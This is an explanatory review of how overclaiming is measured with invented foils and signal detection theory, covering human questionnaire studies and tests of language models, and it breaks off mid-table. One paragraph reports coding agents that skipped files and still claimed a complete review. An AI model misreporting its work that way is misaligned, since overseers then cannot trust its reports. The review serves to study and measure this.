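# Measuring language models' tendency to claim familiarity with sources they do not know

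## Claimed familiarity and how signal detection scores it

Overclaiming means claiming to know something that one does not or cannot know, such as a book that does not exist. Psychologists measure it in people by mixing invented names into a list of real ones and asking which they recognise. Researchers have begun to give versions of this test to language models. A model's false claims of familiarity might come from ignorance, a general tendency to say yes, or a question that strongly encouraged a yes, and counting the claims does not show which.

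Suppose someone asks a model whether it knows *Middlemarch*, by George Eliot, and *The Lanternist of Ghent*, by Edith Varnholm, a book that doesn't exist. The model says it knows both. It could be unable to tell the titles apart, or it could respond far more strongly to *Middlemarch* but say yes to anything that seems even faintly familiar. A developer would want to know which, because better knowledge of literature would help in the first case and a little more caution would help in the second. Signal detection theory, which came out of statistics and the study of perception in the early 1950s (Wixted, 2026, *Signal Detection Theory*), measures each fault with a separate number.

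### What it means for a model to know a book

A person who claims to know a book has usually read it, or at least heard of it. The same claim from a model could mean that the title appeared in its training text, that it can recall the book's contents, or that it can look the book up with a search tool.

A model may be unable to recall a book it was trained on. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books used to train several models. They gave each model 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a book and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. A probability of at least 0.1 percent counted as memorisation. By that measure, most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in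 whole or in part. However, Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel, and could reproduce nearly the whole Harry Potter book from its first few words.

A model that cannot reproduce a book word for word may still know its plot. *OWL* (2025) includes an easier test, in which the model sees a passage with a character's name blanked out and has to supply the name. Models did well on famous books such as *Alice in Wonderland* and *Of Mice and Men*, but scored close to zero on less prominent works. A model can therefore have encountered a minor novel's title many times and still be unable to report anything that happens in it.

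A researcher who wants to know what the model itself knows has to switch search off, or the score will partly reflect how well the model searches. A model that has searched may also have read very little. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked models about facts that had changed since their training. In 53.6 percent of the cases where it searched, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, answered from the snippets on the results page without opening any pages. Asked in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, it ran one search, got 18 results, opened none of them and said yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March.

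AI research also uses "overclaiming" in a related sense, for an agent's false claims about its own actions. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents (models that work through a task with tools) sets of files to review. The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of runs, and explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8 percent of those incomplete runs. The researchers used no invented items, since they could check each claim against the log of the agent's tool use. No such log exists for a model's knowledge, which is what a claim to know a nonexistent novel concerns.

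### Real items and foils

What stands in for the log is the foil. A foil is an invented item that resembles the real ones, so that any claim to know it is false. A real item is a title, name or term in the test that exists. The two kinds of item and the two possible answers give four outcomes:

| | The model claims to know it | The model does not claim to know it |
|---|---|---|
| Real item | Hit | Miss |
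| Foil | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of real items that the model claims to know, and the false-alarm rate is the share of foils it claims to know. The miss rate and the correct-rejection rate can be calculated from these, so a model with a hit rate of 70 percent has missed 30 percent of the real items.

Scoring needs both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, because a model can get a perfect hit rate by claiming to know every source, or avoid all false alarms on foils by claiming to know none. Wixted calls it a surprisingly common mistake in psychology to test only one kind of item and compute an accuracy score from it. In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) likewise criticized earlier questionnaires for scoring only the foils, and designed theirs to use every answer.

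The two kinds of error do not carry equal weight, however, because a claim to know a foil is false under any definition of "know", while a denial of a real item may be accurate. The title may never have appeared in the training data, or may have appeared once and left no trace, and outsiders seldom have the data to check. A miss can therefore reflect either caution or ignorance, and the hit rate depends heavily on how famous the real items are. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) addresses this by separating well-known works from obscure ones, defined as those with at least 2 and fewer than 50 citations.

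Foils must first be shown not to exist, since an invented title can easily turn out to belong to an obscure conference paper. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* describes two checks for its questions with no correct citation. The first rejected any candidate title that matched one in Crossref, OpenAlex, PubMed or CourtListener to within a few characters. The second then used a program that compares texts by meaning to reject any candidate too close to one of the top five search hits. This catches real works under slightly different names, which a comparison of spelling would miss.

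A foil also has to be believable. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) put real scientific terms into a fixed template to create open research questions, then sorted them by how often the terms occur together in published papers. The share of answers that wrongly implied earlier study of the question was 1 percent for nonsense combinations, 7 percent for far-fetched ones and 19 percent for plausible ones. Although the study used questions about the state of research rather than invented titles, the same problem applies to foils. A model can have a low false-alarm rate on implausible foils and a much higher one on plausible ones, so the rate is hard to interpret without seeing the foils.

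A foil can stop working once pages about it are on the web, because a model may then have met the name in training or through search. In early 2024 a team of researchers invented a disease, bixonimania, and posted two blog articles and two mock research papers about it. Chatbots went on to describe the disease as real, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*. If a model now claims to have heard of bixonimania, its claim may be true even though the disease does not exist. Anyone who publishes a list of foils runs the same risk with the next generation of models.

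### Two bell curves and a threshold

Signal detection theory assumes that a yes or no answer depends on an underlying quantity that varies by degree. In *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) describe a person in a memory test who feels some familiarity with each word and says yes whenever the feeling is strong enough. Words from the study list feel more familiar on average, but their familiarity varies, and some new words feel familiar by chance. A plot of how often each strength of familiarity occurs shows two overlapping humps, one for new words and one further to the right for studied words.

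For book titles, the left hump shows the familiarity of the foils and the right hump shows that of the real titles. The respondent claims to know every title whose familiarity exceeds a threshold. The hit rate is the share of the right hump above that threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the left hump above it.

"Familiarity" here means whatever inside a language model makes it more likely to answer yes for one title than for another. The term doesn't imply that the model feels anything. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) scored three models' factual answers this way, using signal detection theory to break performance into components without claiming that models work like human observers.

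To get the position of the humps from the two rates, we assume that both humps are normal distributions (bell curves) with the same width. Statisticians measure width in standard deviations; about 68 percent of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its centre. The function z takes a share and gives the point, in standard deviations from the centre, that has that share of the curve to its left. Half the curve lies left of the centre, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84 percent lies left of the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1. Any spreadsheet can calculate z; in Excel the function is NORM.S.INV.

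Now put the centre of the foil curve at 0, the centre of the real-item curve at some distance d′ (read "d-prime") to the right, and the threshold at t. The share of foils above t is the false-alarm rate. Because the curve is symmetric, the same share lies below −t, so

z(false-alarm rate) = −t.

The threshold lies d′ − t below the centre of the real-item curve, and the share of real items above it is the hit rate, so

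z(hit rate) = d′ − t.

Subtracting the upper line from the lower one removes the threshold:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Sensitivity measures how well the respondent tells real items from foils. It is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. At 0, the curves coincide and the respondent cannot tell the items apart.

The readiness to say yes comes from the position of the threshold. The natural reference point lies halfway between the centres, at d′/2, where the curves cross and a given degree of familiarity is equally typical of a real item and of a foil. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from that point, t − d′/2. In terms of the two rates,

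c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

A negative c means that the threshold is left of the midpoint and the respondent claims familiarity readily, while a positive c means that the respondent is cautious. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, the foils are centred at 0, the real items at 2, and the threshold is at 0.5. The respondent then claims 93.32 percent of the real items and 30.85 percent of the foils, and the formulas give a d′ of 2 and a c of −0.5.

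The sign of c is worth checking in any published source, because some authors leave out the minus. Paulhus and colleagues reversed the scale so that high scores mean more claiming. Wixted's article uses both versions. In the text, a respondent who leans towards yes gets −1, while in a table, another who leans the same way, with a hit rate of 0.98 and a false-alarm rate of 0.40, gets +0.90.

The assumption of equal width is the weakest part of the signal detection model. Testing it requires graded answers rather than yes-or-no ones, and it failed in every condition for all three language models Cacioli tested.

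### Three models, 200 titles

Take a test with 100 real titles and 100 foils, and three imaginary models.

| | Real titles claimed | Foils claimed | z(hit rate) | z(false-alarm rate) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 30 | 1.28 | −0.52 | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Model B | 70 | 10 | 0.52 | −1.28 | 1.81 | +0.38 |
| Model C | 70 | 30 | 0.52 | −0.52 | 1.05 | 0 |

A and B distinguish real titles from foils equally well, but B has a higher threshold for claiming familiarity. Lowering that threshold by about three quarters of a standard deviation would give B 20 more hits and 20 more false alarms, matching A's results. C is worse at distinguishing real titles from foils. It makes as many false claims as A but gets 20 fewer hits, and no change in its threshold would raise its d′ above 1.05. Ranking the models by false claims or hits alone is therefore misleading. B ranks first on false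 claims, with A and C tied, while A ranks first on hits, with B and C tied.

A and C have the same threshold for claiming familiarity, 0.52 standard deviations above the average foil, as their equal false-alarm rates show. C's criterion in the last column is zero and A's is not, because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves and A's curves are further apart. A's neutral threshold is therefore higher, so their shared threshold counts as eager for A and neutral for C.

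Plain accuracy gives the right order in this example, with 80 percent correct for A and B and 70 percent for C, but only because A and B happen to be mirror images. Wixted gives an example where accuracy fails. One respondent recognises 84 percent of old faces and wrongly accepts 16 percent of new ones, while another recognises 98 percent and wrongly accepts 50 percent. Accuracy is 84 percent for the first and 74 percent for the second, which looks like a clear difference in memory, but d′ is about 2 for both.

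Researchers already apply this separation to other judgements by language models. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses d′ and c to separate how well models discern when to act from how readily they act. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) is closer to the overclaiming test and also uses the word "foil". Its foils are wrong answers to 1,929 trivia questions, and the model has to spot the error. Some foils are plausible, some are clearly wrong and some come from another field. This measures whether a model can reject a false answer to a genuine question, but not whether it would deny knowing a book that does not exist.

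Signal detection formulas measure sensitivity and criterion separately, but changing a model's settings can affect both. Cacioli varied the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, expecting only the criterion to change. The criterion did change, but measured sensitivity also rose, while the share of correct answers fell. A researcher who changes a prompt or setting to make a model more cautious should therefore recompute both measures.

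### When a model claims no foils at all

The formula fails if a model claims none of the foils, as a careful model may. A bell curve thins out towards the edges without ever reaching zero, so no point on it has exactly 0 of the area to its left, and z(0) is minus infinity. The formula also fails if a model claims every real item, because z(1) is plus infinity. A false-alarm rate of 0 in a test with 30 foils means only that the model claimed none of those 30, and it might still claim others.

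The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of claims and 1 to the number of items, for both real items and foils, before the rates are computed. Zero false alarms in 30 become 0.5/31, or about 1.6 percent, which gives a z of about −2.14. Advocates apply the correction to every respondent, not only those with extreme rates, so that all scores are treated the same way. It changes ordinary scores only slightly. Model A's d′, for example, falls from 1.81 to 1.78.

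An older rule replaces a rate of zero with 0.5 divided by the number of items and leaves ordinary rates unchanged. In *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, Hautus (1995) compared this rule with the log-linear correction by simulating 10,000 experiments for each of many combinations of sensitivity, threshold and number of trials. The log-linear correction was usually closer to the true value, and its errors always made d′ too low, while the older rule could make it too high or too low. In one case with 100 trials, a true d′ of 3 and a strict threshold, the older rule gave an average of 3.12 and the log-linear correction gave 2.98. Neither rule corrects for a badly matched test. With 100 trials and respondents who said yes to nearly everything, the older rule gave an average of 0.56 when the true d′ was 1.

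For a cautious model the correction has an awkward side effect, because the number of foils starts to determine the score. Consider a model that claims 70 of 100 real titles and no foils:

| Foils in the test | Corrected false-alarm rate | d′ | c | True false-alarm rates that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5% | 2.21 | +0.59 | up to about 26% |
| 30 | 1.6% | 2.66 | +0.81 | up to about 9.5% |
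| 100 | 0.5% | 3.10 | +1.03 | up to about 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 3.81 | +1.39 | up to about 0.3% |

The last column gives the highest true false-alarm rate at which a model would still have at least a 5% chance of producing no false alarms. The model behaves identically in every row, but its d′ rises from 2.21 to 3.81 because the test gets longer. Scores from tests with different numbers of foils are therefore not comparable when false alarms are at or near zero. Wixted advises fixing the procedure before relying on a correction, which here means writing more foils and more believable ones.

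Short tests also hide differences between models with low false-alarm rates. A model that claims one foil in a hundred has about a 74 percent chance of completing a 30-foil test without a false alarm. A model that claims one in twenty has about a 21 percent chance, and when neither has a false alarm, their records on foils are identical. With 300 foils, the second model would have practically no chance of avoiding a false alarm.

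## The Over-Claiming Questionnaire of 2003

The Over-Claiming Questionnaire mixes 120 real items with 30 foils, which are made-up items, and gives each respondent one score for knowledge and another for readiness to claim knowledge. Paulhus and colleagues, psychologists at the University of British Columbia, described it in 2003 along with four studies of students. In two of the studies, they tried to shift the scores by warning people about the foils or asking them to make a good impression.

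### The trouble with asking people about themselves

People often describe themselves too favourably in questionnaires, which psychologists call self-enhancement, and their answers alone rarely reveal it. Some older scales treat denying ordinary faults, such as ever swearing, as a sign of exaggeration, but Paulhus and colleagues point out that the person may be telling the truth. Other researchers compared people's ratings of themselves with their ratings of others, but this method has the same flaw because some people really are above average.

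A better check compares the self-description with an outside criterion, such as an IQ test for self-rated intelligence or acquaintances' ratings for self-rated personality, and treats the gap as exaggeration. Paulhus and colleagues considered this the most convincing method then available, but it requires a second set of data on every respondent. A foil avoids this requirement because the researcher already knows the right answer.

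Phillips and Clancy introduced the term "over-claiming" in 1972, in a consumer survey that asked people how familiar they were with a set of invented items and added up their ratings to get a score. Randall and Fernandes used a similar method in a 1991 study of students' reports of their own misconduct. Their five questions covered films, products, music albums, television programmes and designer labels, according to *Do Phantom Questions Measure Social Desirability?* (Franzen and Mader, 2019). Neither team scored any real items, so neither could measure knowledge.

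Stanovich and Cunningham (1992), in *Studying the consequences of literacy within a literate society*, wanted to know what reading does for people's minds, so they needed to measure how much people had read rather than how much they over-claimed. They used a list of authors, half of them invented as foils, and subtracted the share of foils a person claimed to know from the share of real authors. The resulting score corrects for bluffing but doesn't show how much a person bluffed. Someone who claims 60 percent of the real authors and 10 percent of the foils gets the same score as someone who claims 80 percent and 30 percent.

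### 150 items, one in five invented

Paulhus and Bruce presented a first version of their questionnaire in 1990. They took most of the items from the appendix to E. D. Hirsch's *Cultural Literacy*, which lists some 4,600 names and terms that he thought an educated American should recognise. Two of the ten categories cover literature, one for books and poems and one for authors and characters. The others cover history, art, language, the social, physical and life sciences, popular culture, and consumer products. Each category contains 12 real items and 3 foils.

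The physical sciences page lists 12 real terms, including the Manhattan Project, asteroid, plate tectonics and photon. Mixed in with them are foils, or terms that do not exist, such as "cholarine", "ultra-lipid" and "plates of parallax". Respondents rate each item from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well"), and any rating above 0 for a foil counts as overclaiming. In *Measuring cognitive ability with the overclaiming technique* (Paulhus and Harms, 2004), students took the test with no time limit, and all finished within 15 minutes.

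Paulhus and colleagues acknowledge a problem with the foil "cholarine", which looks like "chlorine". A person who has heard of chlorine may take the word for a misprint and rate the real element, while a person who hasn't has no reason to claim it, so partial knowledge can produce a false alarm. They also say that they kept foils that helped to tell narcissists from other people, so the link they report between overclaiming and narcissism may partly reflect how they chose the foils.

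Franzen and Mader measured how much more often people claim to know an invented item when it resembles a real one. They wrote ten pairs of invented items, one in each pair easy to confuse with something real, and showed each of 365 Swiss students one item from every pair. Only 2 percent claimed to know a musician called Sandy Lawn, but 21 percent claimed to know Bob Cohen. Only 1 percent claimed to know an international organisation called "EBO", but 8 percent claimed to know "WIO", which is one letter away from WHO. In every pair, the item that was easier to confuse drew more claims.

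However, the two items with the highest rates were not proper foils. Futurism, which 49 percent claimed to know as an architectural style, was a real movement in early twentieth-century Italian architecture, so many of those students were probably right. Niki de Saint Phalle, whom 24 percent claimed to know as an author, was a real artist. The effect remains without those two pairs, with 5 to 21 percent of students claiming to know the confusable items and 0 to 9 percent claiming to know the others.

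### Scoring seven grades of familiarity

Signal detection analysis requires yes-or-no answers, but the questionnaire collects ratings from 0 to 6. Paulhus and colleagues therefore converted the ratings six times, first counting every rating above 0 as a claim of familiarity, then every rating above 1, and so on until only a 6 counted. Each cutoff gives a hit rate for the 120 real items and a false-alarm rate for the 30 invented ones, and these two rates give a d′ and a c. The respondent's accuracy score is the average of the six d′ values, and the bias score is the average of the six c values.

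An imaginary respondent shows how this works:

| Ratings that count as a claim | Real items claimed (of 120) | Foils claimed (of 30) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 96 | 12 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| 2 to 6 | 84 | 9 | 1.05 | 0 |
| 3 to 6 | 72 | 6 | 1.09 | +0.29 |
| 4 to 6 | 60 | 3 | 1.28 | +0.64 |
| 5 or 6 | 48 | 2 | 1.25 | +0.88 |
| 6 only | 36 | 1 | 1.31 | +1.18 |
| Average | | | 1.18 | +0.45 |

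The criterion rises from row to row because each cutoff requires more familiarity than the last. Sensitivity should stay the same if both bell curves have the same width. Here it rises too, which in a real respondent would suggest that familiarity varies more among the real items than among the foils, though 30 foils are too few to be sure. The Paulhus Lab kept graded answers in a later version, which has five grades, because graded answers give a curve of hit rates against false-alarm rates instead of a single point.

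At strict cutoffs, however, a single rating can change d′ considerably. With the log-linear correction, the row for ratings of 6 gives a d′ of 1.14, but it would give 1.62 if the respondent had rated that one foil 5 instead of 6. The averaged c is also hard to compare with the c from a yes-or-no test because it includes cutoffs that treat a rating of 4 or 5 as a denial.

For the lowest cutoff, Paulhus and colleagues report the average rates in their first study. The students claimed at least slight familiarity with 44 percent of the real items and 25 percent of the foils, or about 53 real items and seven or eight foils each. Putting those averages into the formulas gives

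d′ = z(0.44) − z(0.25) = −0.15 + 0.67 = 0.52

c = −½ [z(0.44) + z(0.25)] = −½ (−0.15 − 0.67) = +0.41.

This calculation uses group means, so the average of the students' individual scores would differ somewhat. Still, it suggests that the students distinguished real items from foils only modestly well, about half as well as Model C, the weakest of the three imaginary models. The positive c means that they leaned towards caution, although they claimed familiarity with a quarter of the foils. On the reversed scale that Paulhus and colleagues use, c is −0.41.

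### Why they chose c

Paulhus and colleagues considered the false-alarm rate the easiest measure of overclaiming to understand, but rejected it as their main index because it often rises and falls with the hit rate, and so mixes exaggeration with honest reports of knowledge. It also uses only one fifth of the answers, which makes it less reliable. They still got similar results with it, and suggest it as a simpler alternative for researchers who adjust statistically for the hit rate. In their fourth study, that adjustment raised the false-alarm rate's correlation with self-esteem from .17 to .26.

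The most popular index of bias was beta, the ratio of the heights of the two curves at the threshold. For bell curves of equal width, the natural logarithm of beta is d′ times c, so when d′ is 0, beta is 1, its neutral value, wherever the threshold lies. A person who claims 90 percent of both the real items and the foils gets a beta of 1, and so does a person who claims 10 percent of both, although their c values are −1.28 and +1.28. Because beta is the same for these two people, it is no use for studying people who claim knowledge they lack.

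The criterion has its own weakness, as Models A and C illustrated. If two respondents have the same false-alarm rate, the one who knows more appears more inclined to claim knowledge. Paulhus and colleagues dealt with this by always entering accuracy and bias together as predictors, so that they compared people with similar accuracy.

Paulhus and Harms also tried two scores that need no z values. Accuracy was the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and bias was the sum of the two rates. Both versions of accuracy predicted IQ almost equally well, with coefficients of .51 and .52. The simpler scores have an advantage for a cautious language model because they need no correction when the false-alarm rate is zero.

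### Do the two scores measure what they should?

In a preliminary study, Paulhus and Bruce gave 44 students the same test twice, eight weeks apart. Accuracy scores from the two sessions correlated at .76 and bias scores at .80, so both were fairly stable. Paulhus and Bruce also reversed the rating scale for one category, to see whether high bias scores came from a habit of writing high numbers. That category's scores correlated with the others just as before, which is evidence against that explanation.

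The first of the four studies in the 2003 paper compared the scores with other measurements of 137 students. The students met in groups of four or five strangers for 20 minutes a week over seven weeks, then rated themselves and one another. They also took a 12-minute IQ test and several personality questionnaires. In the narcissism questionnaire, people choose between statements such as "I would make a great leader" and "I am just an average person".

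| Measure | Coefficient for accuracy | Coefficient for bias |
|---|---|---|
| IQ test | .52 | .17 |
| Narcissism | −.15 | .35 |
| Self-deceptive enhancement (sincere exaggeration of one's merits) | .11 | .30 |
| Impression management (a favourable image for an audience) | −.15 | −.15 |
| Self-rated ability beyond what IQ predicts | .13 | .25 |
| Self-rated personality beyond what the group's ratings predict | .03 | .22 |

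These are standardised regression coefficients. The .35 means that, among students with the same accuracy, those with one standard deviation more bias scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on narcissism, on average. Accuracy went with IQ and bias went with self-enhancement, roughly as the questionnaire's makers wanted, although bias also had a small, statistically significant link to IQ.

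Bias also predicted how much group members rated a student as a braggart or egotist, with a coefficient of .35. The coefficients for the two gap measures, which need an outside criterion, were .30 and .26. The differences were not significant, but the questionnaire with foils did at least as well as the more laborious method.

The fourth study addressed the debate over whether flattering illusions about oneself are good for mental health. Paulhus and colleagues gave 157 students the questionnaire to take home, measured their self-esteem and resilience, and asked two people who knew each student well to rate how well adjusted the student was. Students with high bias scores reported higher self-esteem (.30), more resilience (.25) and better adjustment (.21), but their friends and relatives did not rate them as better adjusted (−.11, not significant). Adding narcissism to the analysis weakened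 the links with the self-reports but did not remove them.

Paulhus and colleagues found that bias correlated with sincere exaggeration but not with managing an audience's impression, and concluded that habitual overclaimers mostly believe their claims. Later researchers disputed what the bias score measures, and *Does the Over-Claiming Questionnaire measure over-claiming?* (2016) linked it to careless answering instead.

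### Warning people, and asking them to impress

If people overclaim because they expect no one to check, a warning should make them more careful. In the second study, 239 students rated a 90-item version while a projector showed the items one at a time and someone read them aloud. Half the students, chosen at random, had a cover sheet with the sentence "Note that some of the items in this inventory do not exist" at the bottom. The other students' sheets said that some items were very difficult. Paulhus and colleagues report that the warned students had lower bias scores. Narcissistic students still overclaimed more than the others (.26), and the warning reduced their claims by about as much as everyone else's.

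The evidence for the drop is less clear than that summary suggests. The analysis kept only those warned students who afterwards said they had noticed the warning, and they may have been more attentive to begin with. More narcissistic students were also more likely to say they had seen a warning, whether or not their sheet carried one. The paper also gives the warning's coefficient as positive .19, which under its own coding would mean that the warning raised bias. The text states that bias fell, so the sign is probably a mistake. An independent experiment by Jones, Calsyn and colleagues, *Reducing Overclaiming in Needs Assessments*, supports the text. It found that people claimed to know fewer fictitious agencies after a warning that the list contained some. Giving people a strategy for searching their memory made no difference.

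The effect of a warning on accuracy is unclear. Paulhus and Harms describe what appears to be the same experiment, with 239 students and the same two sentences. They report lower accuracy in the warned group in their results section, but in their discussion they call the change an increase and attribute it to greater care. Accuracy predicted IQ about equally well with a warning (a correlation of .45) and without one (.47).

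In the third study, by contrast, 76 students answered one 30-item version honestly and then a second version while trying to make as positive an impression as possible. They knew that the list contained foils, and their answers were anonymous. Bias was clearly higher on the second version, which shows that the score depends on the situation as well as the person. Bias correlated weakly with narcissism, at .21 under honest instructions and .17 under instructions to impress, though short tests tend to understate such correlations.

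Everyone gave their honest answers first, so some of the rise could come from taking a similar test twice. Paulhus and colleagues reply that repetition has a small effect, about .15, compared with roughly .80 in their data. But the .80 comes from a set of personality questions in the same session, and they don't give a comparable figure for overclaiming.

### What a test of language models would have to copy

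The most important feature is that every item gets the same question, with "never heard of it" among the answers. This is an existence question, meaning one about whether an item exists or whether the respondent knows it. A prompt to summarise an invented novel is a presupposing question, because it takes the novel's existence for granted. A model could then write a false summary because it is going along with the prompt, even if it would have rated the title 0.

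The foils should resemble the real items and belong to the same categories, and they have to be new. Paulhus and colleagues printed a page of their questionnaire that identifies its three foils, and the page has been online for years. When *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) gave the questionnaire to GPT-3.5, the model made no errors in the first two rounds and the researchers dropped the test. New foils should also avoid near-misspellings such as "cholarine", since a model may silently correct the word and rate chlorine. Invented titles with invented authors make this less likely.

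A scale from 0 to 6 needs more explanation for a model than it did for students. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to using models in place of human raters, points out that a request to rate a word's familiarity assumes that the model and the researcher mean the same thing by "familiarity", and doesn't specify whether to rate it for an adult, a child or a language learner. A model might rate *Middlemarch* by how well known it is among readers, so the prompt should ask what the model itself can recall about the book and define each number. If the model then uses only 0 and 6, all six cutoffs give the same result, and the scale provides no more information than a yes-or-no question.

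Conditions must be the same for every model. Paulhus and colleagues caution that warning only some respondents about the foils spoils comparisons between respondents, and Paulhus and Harms recommend warning everyone. A tester can afterwards repeat the whole test with and without a warning, or with an instruction to appear well read, and measure how much d′ and c change. Each repetition should start a fresh conversation, because earlier answers left in the context may bias the model toward matching them. Paulhus and colleagues told the students who took the questionnaire home not to look anything up, and a tester can enforce the same rule for a model by switching off search.

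The hardest part to reproduce with language models is the evidence that the scores are valid. For people, that evidence came from comparing the scores with IQ tests, personality scales and acquaintances' opinions, in samples of 76 to 239 students. A model's accuracy score could be checked against its answers to factual questions about the books it rated as highly familiar. Its bias score has no such obvious check, because nobody has shown that a narcissism questionnaire measures narcissism in a model. Running one model 137 times would not replace testing 137 students, because the runs share the same training. Repeated runs would show how much that model's answers vary, but not whether models that overclaim more also differ in other ways.

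## What claims about nonexistent items reveal in people

Psychologists still disagree about what the bias score measures in people. Paulhus and colleagues interpreted it as self-enhancement, but several later studies found weaker links to self-enhancement, or none. *What does overclaiming represent?* (Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues, 2019) lists possible explanations, including deliberate attempts to impress, careless answering and even real knowledge of the subject.

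### Why someone might claim a foil

Suppose a student says she knows "plates of parallax", one of the foils in the 2003 questionnaire. Her claim is false under all of the explanations below, but they lead to different predictions about who else will make it.

| Explanation | How the false claim comes about | Who should claim the most foils |
|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | She sincerely thinks of herself as well informed, and answers to match | People who also overrate themselves in other ways, such as narcissists |
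| Impression management | She knows that she has never heard of it, but wants to look clever | People with something to gain, unless they expect a check |
| Felt expertise | She believes she is good at physics, so she assumes she must have met the term | People who rate their knowledge of that subject highly, whatever they actually know |
| False recognition | She has heard of plate tectonics and of parallax, so the phrase sounds right | People with some real knowledge, especially when the foil resembles a real term |
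| Openness | Curiosity has led her to read a little about many things, so many names sound familiar | Curious people, whether or not they are honest |
| Carelessness | She ticks boxes without reading them | People who answer carelessly elsewhere in the questionnaire |

Some of these explanations overlap. Openness would lead to overclaiming largely by causing false recognition, and felt expertise can look much like self-enhancement. The clearest difference between felt expertise and self-enhancement is that people who want to feel knowledgeable have a reason to overclaim in many subjects, while people who infer knowledge from expertise should overclaim mainly in the subjects they think they know.

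### Feeling like an expert

Felt expertise has the most direct experimental support. *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2015) reports five studies in which participants rated their familiarity with terms from a subject, including invented ones such as "pre-rated stocks" in finance and "meta-toxin" in biology. The studies had 570 participants in total, according to *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do* (Fradera, 2015).

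In Studies 1a and 1b, people who thought they knew more about finance claimed to know more of the invented financial concepts, regardless of how much they actually knew. In Study 2, which compared topics, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about biology, for example, overclaimed in biology in particular. Fradera reports that the link remained after the researchers controlled for how much people thought they knew in general. This is hard to explain by carelessness or a habit of choosing high numbers, since either should raise claims in every topic.

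In Study 3 the researchers warned some participants that the list contained fictitious concepts. Those participants chose "never heard of it" more often, but the self-described experts among them still claimed to know more of the fictitious concepts than the others did. The researchers concluded that a wish to impress does not explain the link between self-described expertise and these false claims. *Impossible Knowledge*, an Association for Psychological Science column on the study, goes further and calls the claims mistaken rather than dishonest.

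The narrower conclusion is safer. The warning reduced claims overall, and some of the missing claims may have been bluffs. Others may have come from honest people who learned that a vague sense of familiarity was not enough and raised their threshold for claiming familiarity. The warning also doesn't help distinguish between felt expertise and self-enhancement. In the 2003 warning experiment, narcissists also kept overclaiming more than other people, which Paulhus and colleagues took as evidence for self-enhancement.

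Study 4 is the strongest of the five because it changed how expert people felt. Participants took a quiz on US geography before rating a list of places, and those given an easy quiz claimed to know more nonexistent places than those given a difficult one. The researchers decided who took which quiz, so personality differences are unlikely to explain the result. It is still possible that, instead of feeling more expert, people who took the easy quiz expected the list to be easy too and assumed that all its places were well known.

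In a paper announced in an organisational behaviour journal's newsletter in March 2025 (OBHDP, 2025), the same three researchers also argue that overclaiming depends on the information people have around them at the time. If so, the same person could claim a foil in one list and reject it in another.

### Does real knowledge help or hurt?

The 2015 result concerned people who thought of themselves as experts, although Fradera's headline describes experts themselves as especially prone to overclaiming. In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) distinguished real from self-perceived expertise and found that true experts were less likely to overclaim, while self-perceived experts were more likely to. Real expertise also protected people more when they thought highly of their own knowledge. The people most likely to overclaim were therefore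 those who rated themselves highly and knew little.

This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of false recognition, in which every additional fact a person knows gives a foil one more thing to resemble. It fits better with a more modest version, in which partial knowledge produces the most false claims. For example, a student probably needs to have heard of Leonard Cohen to half-recognise Bob Cohen, the invented musician in Franzen and Mader's experiment, but one who knows Leonard Cohen's songs well is unlikely to make the mistake.

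Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues (2017), in *Openness to (reporting) experiences that we never had*, expected overclaimers to be curious, and also to be disingenuous and self-centred, which personality researchers call low honesty-humility. Across four studies with six samples and a meta-analysis, overclaiming was associated with openness to experience, but none of the studies linked it to honesty-humility. The third and fourth studies compared several mechanisms, and the best explanation was that curious people pick up knowledge from ideas and the arts. Years of formal education also contributed, though less.

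The two sets of findings need not conflict. Openness leads people to explore widely, which may leave them half knowing many names, while the 2024 paper concerns expertise in a topic. Curious people may also consider themselves knowledgeable, in which case felt expertise would explain part of the openness effect. Either way, the lack of a link to honesty-humility is evidence against treating people who claim foils in an ordinary research questionnaire as liars.

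### Three invented terms and 40,550 teenagers

Jerrim, Parker and Shure (2023), in *Overclaiming. An international investigation using PISA data*, analysed responses from 40,550 pupils aged 15, while most studies of overclaiming use a few hundred people. The pupils took part in PISA 2012, the OECD's international study of school achievement, and came from nine English-speaking countries, counting the four parts of the United Kingdom separately. They rated 16 mathematical terms on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well, understand the concept". Three of the terms do not exist: "proper number", "subjunctive scaling" and "declarative fraction".

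The researchers combined the three ratings into one overclaiming score, which they expressed in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Difference in overclaiming |
|---|---|
| Boys above girls | 0.2 to 0.3 in most countries |
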